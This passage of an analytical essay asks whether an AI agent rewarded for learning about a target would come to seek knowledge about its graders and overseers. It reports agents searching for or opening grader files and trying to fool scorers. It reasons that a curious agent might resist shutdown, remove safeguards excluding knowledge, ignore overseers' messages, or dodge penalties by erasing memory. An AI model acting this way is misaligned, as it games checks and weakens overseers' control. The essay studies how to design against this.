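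This is the best controlled of the three pieces of evidence, but it comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. It also measures how a model uses beliefs that the experimenters gave it, not whether it would look for such beliefs. On the study's tests designed to bring out such searching, early and late versions of the model searched for the grader or opened its files in up to a third of attempts.

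### From scored agents to curious ones

The agents in all three cases were trained with rewards for succeeding at tasks, and none had a curiosity reward. To such an agent, a pass mark is as good as a solution. An agent whose reward depends on its own uncertainty about Z would gain nothing by forging a pass mark, because the mark is not evidence about Z. If it had run out of other ideas, though, it would have as much use for an answer key as Claude did, because the key is evidence about Z. In the Hugging Face incident, the 30 or so agents that mainly sought solutions or other agents' attempts are therefore a better guide to how a curious agent would behave than the 60 that mainly sought the scorer. But if the designers have a grader score the curious agent's answers, it has the same reason as the others to study the grader.

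Many research questions have no answer key because nobody knows the answer yet. For these questions, overseers matter to the agent because they control access and can stop the work. The three cases provide little evidence about either. The closest evidence is the agents' requests for private datasets.

Hard tasks probably play the same role for a curious agent. The restricted reward gives it nothing for showing that a question is unanswerable, since its uncertainty about Z stays the same. It could therefore be at least as persistent as the agents in ExploitGym, and people would presumably build it to answer hard questions. But it would have no reason to sacrifice itself so that others could learn about a scorer, unless its training had also taught it to help them.

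The approval example could serve as a direct test. Experimenters would train agents in simulated laboratories and reward them only for information about Z. Because the experimenters choose Z, they could score the agents' stated probabilities without relying on a record that might contain errors. Every question would be answerable, so that impossible tasks would not affect the results. Before making its one request, the agent could buy a file that reveals which of the two experiments the director prefers. In half of the laboratories, the director would approve only the preferred experiment. In the other half, the director would still have a preference but would approve either experiment. The agent would know which kind of laboratory it was in.

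If the argument about access is right, an agent curious only about Z should give up as much as 0.5 units of reward for the file when the director enforces the preference, and nothing when the director approves everything. An agent also rewarded for learning about the director should give up the same amount when the director enforces the preference, because it would learn the preference anyway from the response to its request. When the director approves everything, this agent should give up as much as a full unit, because the file is the only way to learn the preference.

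The experimenters could then make the questions harder and see whether agents buy the file more often after their own attempts fail. They could also borrow Højmark and colleagues' method and give two copies of an agent opposite beliefs about the director, to check that the agent acts on what it knows. A second file, containing the technician's schedule, would help distinguish agents that mean to comply from those that don't. The most surprising result would be an agent that learned to buy the first file where it needed approval and kept buying it where the director approves everything, since the file would no longer help it learn about Z.

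## Whether knowledge sought as a means becomes wanted for its own sake

If an agent kept buying the director's file after the file had stopped helping it, it would want knowledge about the director for its own sake. The designers never rewarded the agent for having that knowledge, so the desire would have to come from how it learns. Reinforcement learning agents commonly learn by assigning value to the steps that lead to a reward, which looks a lot like turning means into ends.

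### How value moves back along a chain

The method is called temporal-difference learning, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton set it out in 1988. After each step, the agent updates its estimate by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates for the current and next steps, and r and γ are the reward and the discount, as before. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the error in brackets the agent corrects in one update.

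Suppose an agent answers a long series of similar questions. Each time, it reads a manual, uses what it read to calibrate an instrument, and then gets the answer. Getting the answer earns a reward of 1, and the other steps earn nothing. Let the discount be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, and let the estimated value of every step start at zero. The first time through, only getting the answer gains value. The second time, calibration gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because the step after it now has an estimated value of 0.5. Reading the manual gains no value until the third time.

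The estimates stop changing when each unrewarded step is worth 0.9 times the next step, which gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The table also shows what happens if the designers then stop rewarding answers while the agent keeps acting as before.

| | Reading the manual | Calibrating | Getting the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 rewarded question | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
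| After 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Eventually | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After 1 unrewarded question | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| After 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

After two unrewarded questions, the agent values the answer at only 0.25 but still values the manual at 0.81. The agent keeps valuing the means after it has largely stopped valuing the end, but not for long. After ten questions, almost none of the manual's value remains. The value falls only if the agent keeps reading manuals and learning from the results. If the developers stop the learning when they release the agent, as they usually do with language models, the manual's value will stay at 0.81.

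The number alone doesn't show whether the agent wants to read the manual for its own sake. An agent that distinguishes open questions from answered ones can keep two estimates for the same manual, 0.81 while the question is open and 0 once it has the answer. It will then lose interest as soon as it has the answer, without having to unlearn anything. But an agent that has only seen the manual while a question was open has had no chance to learn the second estimate.

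Brains seem to do something similar. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons first fired when a monkey got juice, and after training they fired at the signal that predicted the juice.

### From one manual to finding things out

Byrnes assumes that a brain-like AGI would learn by a similar rule, except that value would attach to concepts in its world model. In *The technical alignment problem*, he explains that the agent assigns credit to whatever it thinks caused the reward. If Tessa punches you and you mistake her for her identical twin, Jessa, you will feel nervous around Jessa. Superstitions arise in the same way. Such an agent's value function can judge a new thought only by comparing parts of it with thoughts that already have values.

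Reading the manual and calibrating the instrument are both ways of making progress on the target question and of finding out how things work. Suppose the agent's value function adds up a weight for each concept a plan involves, and during training these two concepts always occur together in steps worth 0.9. If both weights start at zero and share every correction equally, each ends up at 0.45. The total is right, so there is no error left to correct. If the agent then comes across the manual for the office coffee machine, it values reading it at 0.45, because doing so involves finding out how things work but makes no progress on the target question.

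Reading a few useless manuals would correct this, because the only weights that fit the agent's experience with both useful and useless manuals are 0.9 for progress on the question and 0 for finding out how things work. However, the agent has to be able to tell in advance which manuals bear on its question, and this can be hard, as with the tree rings that recorded a solar storm. If one manual in ten leads to an answer and the agent can't tell which, the value it learns for reading any of them settles at 0.081. The agent will then look mildly curious about everything, but only because it has correctly estimated how often knowledge is useful.

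### A mind that only calculates

Byrnes writes that things that lead to desirable consequences "tend to become themselves desirable". His example is an agent that wants to obey the law and therefore comes to want to keep wanting to obey it. But he calls a plan desirable if the value function scores it highly, and a plan can score highly purely as a means.

Byrnes also gives an example from his own life. He has sometimes wanted to do something so much that he read an extremely boring book because it would help. His curiosity was a reason to stop, since almost anything else would have been more interesting. In the chain above, suppose the boredom of reading the manual has a value of −0.3. Reading it is then worth −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.51, so the agent reads it. Once the agent has the answer, only the −0.3 is left, so it closes the manual. Byrnes thinks the most beneficial sort of AI would seek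 information this way. He compares the opposite view to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, when programs learn from experience how much a queen is worth.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a mind doesn't need to delight in discovery to investigate things. It can instead estimate what a piece of information would be worth and go and get it. Soares has made the same point about survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, so it has a reason to avoid trucks whether or not it fears death.

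One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a surprise. For example, a curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil for no reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people only think of this example because they have a sense of which oddities tend to be worth investigating. A different mind could study past lucky discoveries and adopt a policy based on them. It might always investigate strange noises but dig up discoloured soil only when that took little effort. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human curiosity is a poor guide to useful knowledge. People enjoy stories about Thor's lightning but are bored by the mathematics of real lightning, which is much more useful.

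They also argue that an agent which already accounts for the value of information has no reason to give itself a feeling of curiosity. An agent that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes would foresee that a curious version of itself would spend some resources on discovery and make fewer cubes. It would have no more reason to take a pill for curiosity than a person has to take a pill that makes people love opening car doors.

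This is a good argument that a capable agent doesn't need to want knowledge for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out training producing that want before the agent can do the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, "just like humans did". They also imagine an AI that likes code to use memory efficiently because this once served a goal it has since outgrown.

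### Sailors, rats and keys

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called the human version of this process functional autonomy, meaning that a motive has become independent of whatever first gave rise to it. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after he has made his fortune. A student takes a course because it is compulsory or fits the timetable, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

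Critics objected that Allport had named the change without explaining it. In 1942 David McClelland suggested that some of these motives were just slow to fade, like the manual's value in the table. Allport later distinguished mere persistence, as in routines and addictions, from interests that become part of who a person is.

The student's case is limited as a precedent for AI. People very probably have an innate curiosity drive, so when the subject turned out to be interesting, the student's reward function may have begun to reward the reading. If so, another reward replaced the original motive, and the case doesn't show that a means can stay wanted without any reward. An agent with domain-restricted curiosity would get no reward for knowledge outside its domain, however interesting that knowledge turned out to be.

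Psychology experiments give mixed evidence on whether a means becomes wanted for its own sake. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then put them off the sugar by making them ill after they ate it. Rats that had earned 100 rewards then pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked sugar. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such habits in people through longer training. Using an activity as a means can even reduce the desire to do it for its own sake. In 1973 Mark Lepper and colleagues promised some young children who liked drawing a certificate if they drew. A week or two later, these children chose to spend about half as much time drawing as children who had been promised nothing.

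A habit is also different from a want. A rat may press a lever automatically but be unwilling to learn a new route to it. An agent that wanted to know about its instrument would make new plans to find out.

The closest experiment with an AI system, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, involved keys rather than knowledge. An agent moved around a maze and got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. There were more chests than keys during training, so another key was always useful. When the experimenters moved the agent to mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. "Collect keys" and "collect as many keys as there are chests" had led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent had learned something closer to the simpler rule. The agent was no longer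 learning in the new mazes, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would have kept collecting extra keys if training had continued.

One could run the same test with manuals. Experimenters would train an agent on many questions, give it the answer to a new one from a source it knows to be reliable, and leave the manual within reach. If the agent still reads the manual, they would move the manual somewhere that requires a new plan to reach, to test whether the agent wants to read it or does so out of habit. A second group of agents would train with some questions already answered. If the coffee-machine calculation is right, these agents should stop reading much sooner.

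### What training selects for

We can also ask which tendencies training makes more common, without knowing how a particular agent represents value. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool for this from evolutionary biology, the equation that George Price published in 1970. Leaving out a term for changes that have other causes than selection, it reads

change in the average trait = Cov(success, trait) ÷ average success,

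where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose an agent looks into how its instrument works in 30 per cent of its attempts at a question. These attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063 and average success is 0.59. If training simply copied attempts in proportion to their success, the share that look into the instrument would rise by 0.107, to about 41 per cent.

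A trait doesn't have to cause success to become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simple simulation in which a hidden quality of each action determined the reward. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with this quality but earned no reward itself. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

An agent that wants to understand its instrument for its own sake will behave the same as one that wants to understand it only to get the answer, as long as understanding the instrument always helps. The two agents then succeed equally often, so the covariance in the equation between success and this difference in motive is zero, and selection by reward favours neither.

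Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI that does well in training only because this serves a long-term goal of its own. Such an AI needs extra reasoning, which tells it to stop trying to do well if that ever ceases to serve the goal. The paper suggests that if the AI never uses this reasoning in training, the reasoning may disappear, leaving an AI that simply tries to do well. Similarly, an agent might lose the check "only if this bears on my question" if everything it studied in training did bear on it, and it might then seek knowledge for its own sake. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about what training does to unused reasoning. If the agent sometimes studied useless things in training, it would lose time, and reward would then favour keeping the check.

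More varied training may also make an agent more likely to reason about reward and aim for it. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simplified mathematical model, puts forward this hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training pipelines.

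A simplified version of the model shows why variety might favour a habit that carries over between environments. Suppose that practising a general habit in one environment improves it by one point there and by a tenth of a point in every other environment, while practising a local trick improves it by one point in that environment only. With one environment, the two improve equally fast. With 101 environments, one round of practice in all of them adds 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 points to the habit in every environment and only 1 point to each local trick. If the total amount of training is fixed, there are fewer rounds, but the habit still improves eleven times as fast.

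The full model in *Physics of RL* divides an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and lets each approach improve with use. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, it becomes dominant when there are enough different environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. It also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which *Physics of RL* concedes is probably unrealistic.

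Finding out how things work is one such general strategy. The essay notes that the model could equally describe other patterns that help in enough of the training, such as seeking power as a means. An agent that answers ten thousand chemistry questions with hundreds of different instruments gets varied training even though its reward covers only one subject. The variety of the means is what matters, and a designer who narrows the target may not reduce it.

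But a strategy doesn't become an end in itself just because it carries over between environments. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that arithmetic probably carries over too, and that few people would expect an agent to do sums for pleasure because they had often been useful. Varied training is therefore a reason to expect an agent to develop a habit of investigating things, but a much weaker reason to expect it to want knowledge it can't use.

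The habit may not become general. *RL creates split personas* proposes that with enough reinforcement learning, a model adopts in each context whatever values and beliefs are most likely to earn reward there. The same model can cheat in one setting and seem well aligned in another. On this view, an agent might investigate everything in a laboratory but show no interest in the people who run its payroll. The essay offers no new experiments, but results do differ between models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' test of whether a model sides with the grader, using the open model Olmo 3, and did not find the effect.

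### After the answer

Whether an agent wants outside knowledge as a means or for its own sake hardly affects its behavior while its question remains open, and for the digits of π it might never affect it. The difference matters when the question can be settled. Suppose an agent values a one-bit answer at one unit of reward. If it wants outside knowledge only as a means to that answer, it will give up at most one unit for all of it, and nothing once it is sure of the answer. If it has also come to value outside knowledge for its own sake, at a hundredth of a unit per bit, then a hundred bits about its instruments, informants and overseers are worth as much to it as the answer, and there are always more bits to learn.

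The two agents would also view being switched off differently. Once the first has its answer, it has nothing more to gain, so it has no reason to resist an overseer who ends the project. The second has as much to find out as before, so it may have a reason to resist.

Exploration that is only a means to a goal can still be enormous before it ends. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about eating the tastiest cheesecake. It might use a million years and an entire galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever without trying anything new. It would stop exploring once that no longer helped it find a better cheesecake, but stopping then would not help anyone who had lived in the galaxy.

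If an agent acquired a desire for knowledge that its reward function never rewarded, continued learning should wear it away, as it wore away the manual's value in the table. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive may replace it with a more efficient calculation, though this makes sense only if the AI treats curiosity as a method. An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake would see that it would learn less without this desire, and would refuse to give it up for the same reason the titanium-cube agent refused the pill. Byrnes warns that a sufficiently capable agent may be able to protect its values from further learning by hacking into itself, or by steering its own thoughts so that credit for the reward goes elsewhere. Designers who rely on continued learning to remove an unwanted interest would therefore need it to work before the agent understands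 that it is about to lose that interest.

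## Keeping knowledge out of the agent

If an agent never learns about its overseers, it doesn't matter whether it would have wanted that knowledge as a means or for its own sake. Designers could therefore restrict what the agent can learn instead of trying to shape what it wants to know.

### The basement and the number 333

Yudkowsky named this idea in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015). Under an epistemic exclusion, an AI does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a deliberately crude way. An AI that can examine and change itself must also not want to model that part, or it would remove the restriction. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build this.

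The main obstacle is that most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how one could make an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. If you keep a freezer there, the AI may still predict your electricity bill, the hum in the kitchen floor and how much meat you buy at once. It will predict all three better if it assumes that something large and cold switches on every forty minutes, even if it doesn't call this thing a freezer or place it in the basement. Yudkowsky expected many simple designs to fail this way, because the AI would build something that "wasn't technically a model of your basement" but served the same purpose.

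His other example is a very good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so the usual rule shows that it is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 also shows that it isn't prime. Even if designers blocked both routes, a mathematician who knew that there are 168 primes below 1,000 and found them all among the other numbers would know that 333 isn't prime. To keep out this one fact, the designers would have to damage much of the mathematician's ordinary arithmetic.

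Yudkowsky allows that a real exclusion may not have to be this strict. People would want one for some practical reason, and that reason would usually determine how much exclusion is enough. If they are worried about burglars, for example, the AI can know about the hum as long as it can't tell anyone what is worth stealing.

### The behaviorist genie

The best-developed proposal for excluding a kind of knowledge is the behaviorist genie, which is related to Kumar and Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes one that understands materials and machines very well but models minds only in ways its designers have approved. The entry compares it to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who avoided talking about what goes on inside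 people's heads. Such an AI would be less able to manipulate its programmers or improve itself, and less likely to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation was itself a person.

We can use the chemist with the sales bonus to work out how much information an agent might lose by using an approved model. Suppose the designers let the agent know that she reports falsely 20 per cent of the time, but not that she might have a motive. The agent then gets 0.278 bits from her report. An agent that also knows what motive she might have gets 0.396 bits from the same report, and one that finds out whether she has the bonus gets 0.600 bits. The crude model keeps a little under half of the 0.600 bits, which might be good enough.

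Arbital outlines two ways to build the genie. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to an approved model. It would have to do this for anything people have partly affected, including every paper read by an agent studying solar cells. In the second, the AI is simpler and can't improve itself, and human monitors approve each new subject before the AI models it. Arbital points out that this would be hard to keep up if the AI proposed a new way of modelling people every second.

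Distant alien civilisations should be much easier to exclude. Arbital also proposes that the genie not model them, and notes that this shouldn't disturb the rest of its knowledge, because no aliens are visible. As far as anyone knows, nothing the genie observes depends on them, whereas people affect nearly everything it observes.

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. He thought that would be a frightening bug, and that its cause would probably lead to other problems.

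The agents that attacked Hugging Face support his second objection. They were nearly always trying to fool a program, so a ban on modelling people would have done little to stop them. But the objection is weaker for manipulation, because an AI that knows very little about its judges can't tailor its designs to their particular mistakes.

### Charging for outside knowledge

Designers could also let the agent learn about anything but penalize it for outside knowledge. A commenter on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a 2022 request for principles that would keep an AI open to correction, suggested two penalties. The first would grow with the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of its surroundings, meaning the number of bits that each provides about the other. The second would be a small one for every bit that changes inside the system while it reasons.

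Take the faulty instrument again. The designers pay the agent 1 unit for each bit it learns about Z and charge it λ units for each bit it learns about the fault, B:

r = (fall in H(Z)) − λ × (fall in H(B)).

With q = 0.1, the reading gives the agent 0.531 bits about Z. It gives no information about B, because the display is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whether or not the instrument is faulty, so the agent incurs no penalty. The inspection then gives 0.469 bits about Z and the same amount about B, for a net reward of 0.469 × (1 − λ).

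| | Bits about Z | Bits about B | Reward at λ = 0.5 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only, q = 0.1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Reading and inspection, q = 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.766 | 0.062 |
| Reading only, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading and inspection, q = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Any charge below 1 reduces the agent's reward without changing what it does. Any charge above 1 stops it at 0.531 bits. If q is 0.5, a charge above 1 leaves the agent with nothing, since the reading is useless without the inspection. (If the inspection also uses up 0.3 units of something else, a charge above about 0.36 is enough to prevent it.)

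No choice of λ gets the agent to a certain answer while keeping it ignorant of the fault. Once it has the reading, Z and B determine each other, so for any further evidence E,

H(Z | Y, E) = H(B | Y, E).

Every further bit the agent learns about the target, from any source, is also a bit about the fault. Suppose λ is 2 and the agent can use a second instrument that it knows is sound. Its reading would reveal Z, but it would also show whether the first instrument had been right. The agent would gain 0.469 units and lose 0.938, so it declines to use the second instrument. If the agent had started with the sound instrument, it would have used it, gained a full unit, and then avoided looking at the faulty one.

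An agent can also learn about people without setting out to study them. If a manufacturer promises that a solar cell will last twenty years and the agent finds that it lasts twelve, the agent also learns that the promise was false. After answering a thousand such questions, it will know a lot about which companies mislead their customers.

The designers could penalize the act of inspecting and let the agent keep whatever it learns in other ways. The agent would then accept the sound instrument. But the designers would have to list every act to penalize, and the agent would have a reason to look for one they had left out.

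Penalizing the agent for the knowledge itself requires the designers to find B inside a model that the agent built for itself, which is the freezer problem again. An agent with no concept of a fault might still have learned "reverse the display on this machine", which is the same bit. If the penalty applies only to the concept that the designers have labelled, the agent can avoid it by storing the bit elsewhere. A penalty on anything that carries the same information would also apply to the answer.

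The formula has another loophole. It penalizes the agent when its uncertainty about B falls, so it rewards the agent when that uncertainty rises again. An agent that can erase its own memory could read the display, inspect the instrument, write down Z and delete the rest. It would finish with a full bit of information about Z, no knowledge of the fault and no net penalty, even though it had used that knowledge before deleting it. The designers can close this loophole by never reversing a penalty when uncertainty rises.

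Bits are also a poor measure of how useful or dangerous a fact is. When a thousand questions depended on one instrument with a lasting fault, knowing about the fault was worth 469 units, so the charge would have to exceed 1,000 per bit to stop the agent from checking. The technician's schedule was worth about 0.23 units for one experiment. If learning whether the technician will inspect on a given day takes one bit, a charge of 0.5 per bit deters the agent from finding out while still letting it check the q = 0.1 instrument, as a designer would want. But if the technician inspects every other day, one bit reveals the schedule for good. Over a hundred experiments, that bit is worth about 23 units, so the same charge no longer deters the agent.

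### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Developers have made more progress with the simpler method of removing a subject from the text that a language model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. The stricter version deleted all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total. The other version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

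The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when they had no answer options to compare. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material.

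However, the filtered models could use the missing knowledge as soon as someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. This is the most important limit of filtering for a curious agent, which will usually have a search tool. Filtering determines what the agent knows at the start, but if a missing fact would help with its question and is on the web, the agent still has the same reason to look it up.

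Removing whole documents also misses short passages within the documents that remain. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages that occasionally quoted a few words of French, and the model picked up some basic French. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens, trying to keep out medicine while leaving biology in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the reduction was only equivalent to using about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

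Both methods depend on labelling the text correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but that more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Shilov and Cloud's team tried reserving a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject could change only the reserved part, which they deleted after training. Unlabelled text on the subject tended to change the reserved part too, so labelling mistakes did less damage. On Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, this method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed the learning of everything else by 6 per cent.

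In practice, developers often filter for other things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from the same month, points out that this kind of method requires access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power.

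These results probably don't carry over to knowledge about people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Almost everything anyone has written contains information about how people behave, what they want and when they lie. A filter could remove the names, employers and acknowledgements from chemistry papers, but the agent would lose evidence it needs. In the earlier example of the three chemists, an agent without the names couldn't discover that the two who agree got their answer from the same colleague, so it would be 80 per cent sure when it should be 50 per cent sure.

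### Working out what is missing

An agent may also deduce a fact that nobody told it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 thousands of statements about how far a place called "City 50337" was from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement said where the city was. The model could still often identify it as Paris and name a food eaten there, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. In other tests, models worked out how biased a coin was from the results of individual tosses, or what a function did from pairs of inputs and outputs. The models were unreliable and failed to learn some functions at all, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

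These are old models, and later experiments found related abilities. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can describe behaviour they were trained to display, and they absorb more from sources that were reliable earlier in training. In the second case, the model has learned about the reliability of its sources, which nobody set out to teach it.

In principle, an agent could infer a fact from the little evidence that a filter misses. Suppose 10,000 documents each contain a hint about some yes-or-no fact, and a filter catches 98 per cent of them, leaving 200. If each remaining hint points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of them will point to the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

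Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This contradicts the reasoning above, which implies that filtering should become less effective as models get better at using the scraps it misses. Their result is better evidence than a calculation about ideal readers, but even their largest model is tiny by 2026 standards, and it had no opportunity to reason at length about what it had read.

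Some researchers have withheld far more than one subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931. The model could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws, because later text had slipped through the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff date, its training data probably includes later text.

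Leaks are easier to find than real reconstruction. When Levine and colleagues showed their models a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, the models could write some very simple programs. In the best case, a model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Given the experimental results that led physicists to quantum theory, the model mostly failed and imitated the physics writing of its period, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea.

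These models are much weaker than the best ones of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence that a fact can be kept from a frontier model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better guide for mathematics, because Claude found it with an expert's help even though no training text contained it. Designers can't expect to hide a theorem from an agent that can prove it. A chemist's private measurement is safer, because the agent can't deduce it.

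Never teaching a model something is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff date does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question.

### Whether the agent would leave an exclusion alone

Suppose the designers succeed, and the agent starts work without any ability to model people. A general agent still needs some way to learn skills its designers never thought of, such as repairing a machine that nobody has invented yet. It could use the same ability to build a model of people from scratch. It would only need to notice that some of its evidence comes from sources that behave in complicated ways, and that predicting those sources helps. It could do this without knowing that its designers had left such a model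 out.

An agent that does notice the gap may decide to close it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion that an early, limited AI should be unable to think about distant superintelligences, because reasoning about them might let them influence it. In the essay's story, the AI reads a novella about a mysterious hacker who may not be on Earth, then finds that it can't pursue the thought. The block looks like a safeguard from its creators, but an alien intelligence that had already corrupted the AI would have installed the same block, so the AI removes it to be sure. From what it describes as a single, strange example, the essay concludes that exclusions are probably "metastable", meaning that they last only until something disturbs them.

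The argument also holds without aliens, though. An agent with a gap in its thinking has reason to treat its own mind as a possibly faulty instrument. If the block that causes the gap doesn't change what the agent wants, the agent has a reason to remove the block. For example, if the gap hides the fault in the q = 0.1 instrument, the agent's reward for learning about Z is unchanged, and closing the gap is worth up to 0.469 units to it.

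A penalty is more stable when it is part of the agent's own values. At λ = 2, an agent that has the reading would lose a net 0.469 units by learning about the fault. It leaves the penalty in place because removing it would make the agent worse off by its present values, which is also why the titanium-cube agent refuses the pill. Such an agent does not want to know, as Yudkowsky's definition requires. This approach depends on training the agent to value exactly what the formula specifies, which nobody can guarantee.

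Such an agent could also be harder to supervise. If an overseer tries to tell it that its instrument is broken, the penalty for listening is larger than the gain. If the overseers themselves are the excluded subject, every instruction reveals something about them, so the agent has a reason not to read its messages. The designers would have to exempt instructions from the penalty, and then decide how much the agent may infer from an instruction.

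If an agent's task is bounded in time, knowledge has to be kept out of the agent only until the task is done. Yudkowsky's *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles written for an online novel, requires a limited AI's task to be bounded in time, in space, and in the knowledge and effort it takes. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the agent undoes the exclusion, the chance is about 7 per cent over a week and 97 per cent over a year.

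This reply works well for a question such as how long a particular solar cell lasts, but it doesn't help with the digits of π, where the work never ends. It also assumes that the daily risk stays small. An agent that learns as it works may become more likely each day to find the gap, and one capable enough to find it in the first hour will do so whether its task takes a week or a year.

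## Limiting the agent's horizon, reach or need to know

If designers can't keep knowledge away from a capable agent, they can try to make that knowledge useless to it. Learning how a director decides helps an agent only if the benefit arrives while the agent still cares about it, the agent can act on what it learns, and nobody has already told it the answer. Designers can change any of these conditions without restricting what the agent can learn.

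### Looking one step ahead

An agent with a discount factor of 0 values only the reward from its next action. The answer's value therefore doesn't propagate back to the calibration and the manual, so both keep a value of 0 however often they lead to an answer.

This agent is still interested in its instrument. With q = 0.1, its first choice is between a reading worth 0.531 bits and an inspection worth nothing, so it takes the reading. After that, the inspection is immediately worth 0.469 bits, and the agent wants it as much as an agent that plans years ahead would. A diagnostic program, and a second program to check the first, would also bring some immediate gain.

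The agent loses any reason to prepare. With q = 0.5, it never starts, because neither the reading nor the inspection is worth anything on its own. It also has no reason to learn most of the facts about its overseers that would help a planning agent.

| What the agent could learn | Value to an agent that plans ahead | Value to a one-step agent |
|---|---|---|
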